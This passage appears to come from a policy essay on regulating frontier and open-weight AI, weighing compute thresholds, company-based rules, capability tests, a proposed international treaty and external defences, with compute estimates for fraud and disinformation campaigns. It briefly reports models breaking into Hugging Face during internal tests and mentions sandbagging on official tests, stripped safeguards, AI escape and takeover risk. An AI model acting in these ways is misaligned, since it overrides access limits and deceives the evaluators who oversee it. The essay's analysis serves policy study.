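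Training compute is a reasonable guide to which models will be the most capable at a given date. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models to it. It becomes a worse guide over time, as other developers learn to match those models with less compute. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP drops below the EU's threshold after one year. If it falls threefold each year, this takes about two years.

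The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms as one possible reason. Better algorithms could justify raising or lowering it, depending on the regulator's aim. A regulator who wants to cover only the leaders should raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who wants to cover a fixed level of danger should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests raising it.

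### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of on individual models. A rule based on one model's properties can miss the many risks that depend on a company's conduct, such as how well it protects its weights and research secrets and how it uses a model internally before release. They suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development could trigger the rules, so that universities and start-ups would be exempt.

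The incidents of 2026 support the case for regulating companies' conduct. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. Final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a regulator who looked only at those runs would have missed most of the company's research.

The argument for basing oversight on company size is much weaker for capabilities that already exist. A small company that downloads Kimi K3 and removes its safeguards has little revenue and spends almost nothing on research, so thresholds based on either would miss it. Chemical regulators avoid this problem by regulating by the amount of a substance, whoever owns it.

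Revenue is also a poor measure of an AI developer's resources, because a company with eager investors, such as Z.ai, can spend far more than it earns. A test based on research spending would at least measure something the company needs to build a dangerous model.

### Testing for the danger itself

A capability test measures something much closer to the hazard than computing or company size. A model that can take over a hardened network gets the same result whether it was cheap or expensive to build. The result also doesn't depend on how the developer built the model, so nobody has to prove distillation or estimate a rival's training run.

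But a developer knows the test result only after training, when somebody could already steal the weights. Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's researchers thought they might have underestimated gpt-oss, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests. Regulators can correct a mistake about a closed model after release by ordering changes, but the test of an open-weight model has to be right before release.

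Testing a model's hacking ability need not be too expensive for small developers. Once the UK's AI Security Institute had built its Zero Energy test network, the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A government that already has such a test could run it on a small company's model for a few thousand dollars. Testing biological ability is harder because the most informative trials need laboratories and volunteers.

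Compute could still help decide which models to test. The EU's system partly works this way: crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that evidence about the model can overturn. To include all four Chinese models from early 2026, the EU would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²⁴. That would be manageable, since a training run of this size still costs millions of dollars. Further reductions would be harder to justify as the threshold approached the amount of compute that ordinary businesses use.

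### Puri's simulated campaigns

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, studied what would happen at the bottom of that range. Puri first collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard benchmarks. The number of parameters needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to these benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend.

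Puri then asked how much computing a single attacker would need to repeat four kinds of real campaign with models of under 30 billion parameters:

- emails in the style of a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million, with about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees
- roughly 100,000 fake nude images, as in the extortion schemes that followed the DeepNude app
- a phone scam in which a cloned voice answers the victim within a second or two
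- about 65,000 social media posts over two weeks, the output of a network of 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum

For each campaign, Puri worked out how many texts, images and audio clips the attacker would need to generate. He measured how much computing each item took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center chip, using small open models such as Mistral 7B and Stable Diffusion. He then ran many simulations with different model sizes, message lengths and timescales, and widened the range tenfold at each end to allow for steps he had missed and for more efficient software.

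For every campaign, most of the estimated range fell within the capacity of one V100 or one high-end Apple computer, neither of which was under American export controls. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimates, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. The calculation assumes that models this small are good enough to fool people. Puri cites experiments in which small models were persuasive or produced fakes that were hard to spot, but admits that nobody has fully proved the assumption for these campaigns.

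Finally, Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI, and reports that each of the five needs more computing than any of the campaigns. If so, a limit low enough to stop the attackers would stop call centers and biologists first. His own inputs don't quite support this. The Brexit-style campaign involves 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 to 600,000 trillion. The other figures in this table are Puri's:

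| Activity | Trillions of FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call center | 10–100 |
| Checking a day's email at a 1,000-person organization for phishing | 100–1,000 |
| Writing the posts for a Brexit-style campaign | 10,000–600,000 |
| Recognizing objects from a self-driving car for four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
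| Training a recommendation engine | 1 million–10 million |

Two of the five ordinary uses need less than the campaign, two overlap with it, and only the recommendation engine clearly needs more. Puri's email figure is probably too low, because his stated inputs multiply to 10 million tokens instead of the 800,000 he gives, but correcting it would only bring email level with the smallest campaigns.

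A limit on computing still could not separate legitimate uses from harmful ones, because the two overlap. Even the largest version of the Brexit-style campaign uses less than one ten-millionth of the compute set by the EU's training threshold.

None of these harms meets California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than $50 million. Puri says the Brexit campaign is thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of posts isn't evidence that it did. The study shows that compute rules can't prevent fraud and propaganda that need little computing power. The rules might still delay catastrophic capabilities, because the hardest steps in a serious cyberattack have so far needed much larger models.

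Puri accepts that computing limits would do more against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. His counterexample is an attacker who uses little computing to design a deadly pathogen. Nobody has shown that a small model can do this, but if one could, a computing limit would not help.

### A treaty with much lower limits

One response to falling compute requirements is to lower the compute limit drastically and try to stop the requirements from falling further. MIRI, the institute that published Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, proposed this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, including those in clusters only slightly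 larger than 16 H100s. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run at the monitoring threshold would cost between $12,000 and $56,000, and one at the ban threshold between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

The proposal also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient. Without that restriction, by Ho's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in two years. The EU and California can only adjust their thresholds after training has become more efficient.

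The cap might itself prevent some gains in efficiency if the biggest ones appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. But researchers could still look for methods that suit small runs and test them on a few chips, and inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data center. If Byrnes is right that a different kind of algorithm could run on a gaming computer, oversight would depend almost entirely on the research ban.

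A treaty also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K3's, even if it prevents the next generation of models. This is a smaller flaw in MIRI's plan than it would be in a plan against hacking, because MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. The political obstacles are larger, since the United States ruled out compulsory licensing in its June order and a treaty of this kind would require much more than licensing.

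### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can make models safe against misuse, because a model often has no information about how its answer will be used. A phishing email may look just like a marketing email, so the recipient's spam filter is a better place to stop it. They would put most of the effort into such defences, which work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

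For example, the June order creates a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and distribute repairs in order of urgency. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations are the least able to strengthen their defenses in the months before open-weight models catch up with frontier models. The clearinghouse may protect better against hacking with open-weight models than the order's testing scheme does, because repairs help even if the attacker's model was never tested.

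The equivalent in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A novice with perfect instructions from a model would still have to pass these checks to buy the DNA. Screening works less well against a new design, which may not resemble any of the pathogen sequences used for comparison.

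Puri points out the limits of relying on defence. Designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population, and many organizations lack the money or staff to install protections already available to them. Spam filters and DNA screening also do little against an AI system that has escaped human control and is looking for unprotected targets. These defences are worth building whichever regulatory trigger is used, but they don't settle whether a company should publish a particular model.

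### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight releases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to answer that question in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping those models closed and well protected.

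Most years would have no such deaths. The average comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of the average must come from a higher probability or from worse pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to commit bioterrorism and on whether early attacks would inspire others.

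Greenblatt nonetheless thinks that people worried about larger risks should not campaign against such releases. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, mostly in takeovers. Open weights might lower the risk of takeover by letting independent researchers study capable models freely and by showing the public what AI can do. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, so cutting the expected toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the added pandemic risk.

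The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover, and there is little evidence that they do. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing only small models could provide most of the benefit with less danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He refuses to advocate for the releases, which he describes as accepting "a large tax in blood" in exchange for it.

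He wants any company that publishes such a model to test it properly, filter virology out of its training data and push for better DNA screening. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk, but only until models can substantially help with advanced weapons research.

Greenblatt thinks publishing weights will probably become harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy itself and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but leans the same way. Closed models may be close to speeding up algorithmic progress that much, since METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.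 Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones.

He expected large companies and governments would probably stop publishing models by the time the models became that capable, so he saw little need to campaign for this. Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 after only a short delay, despite its hacking ability, is a reason to doubt that prediction.
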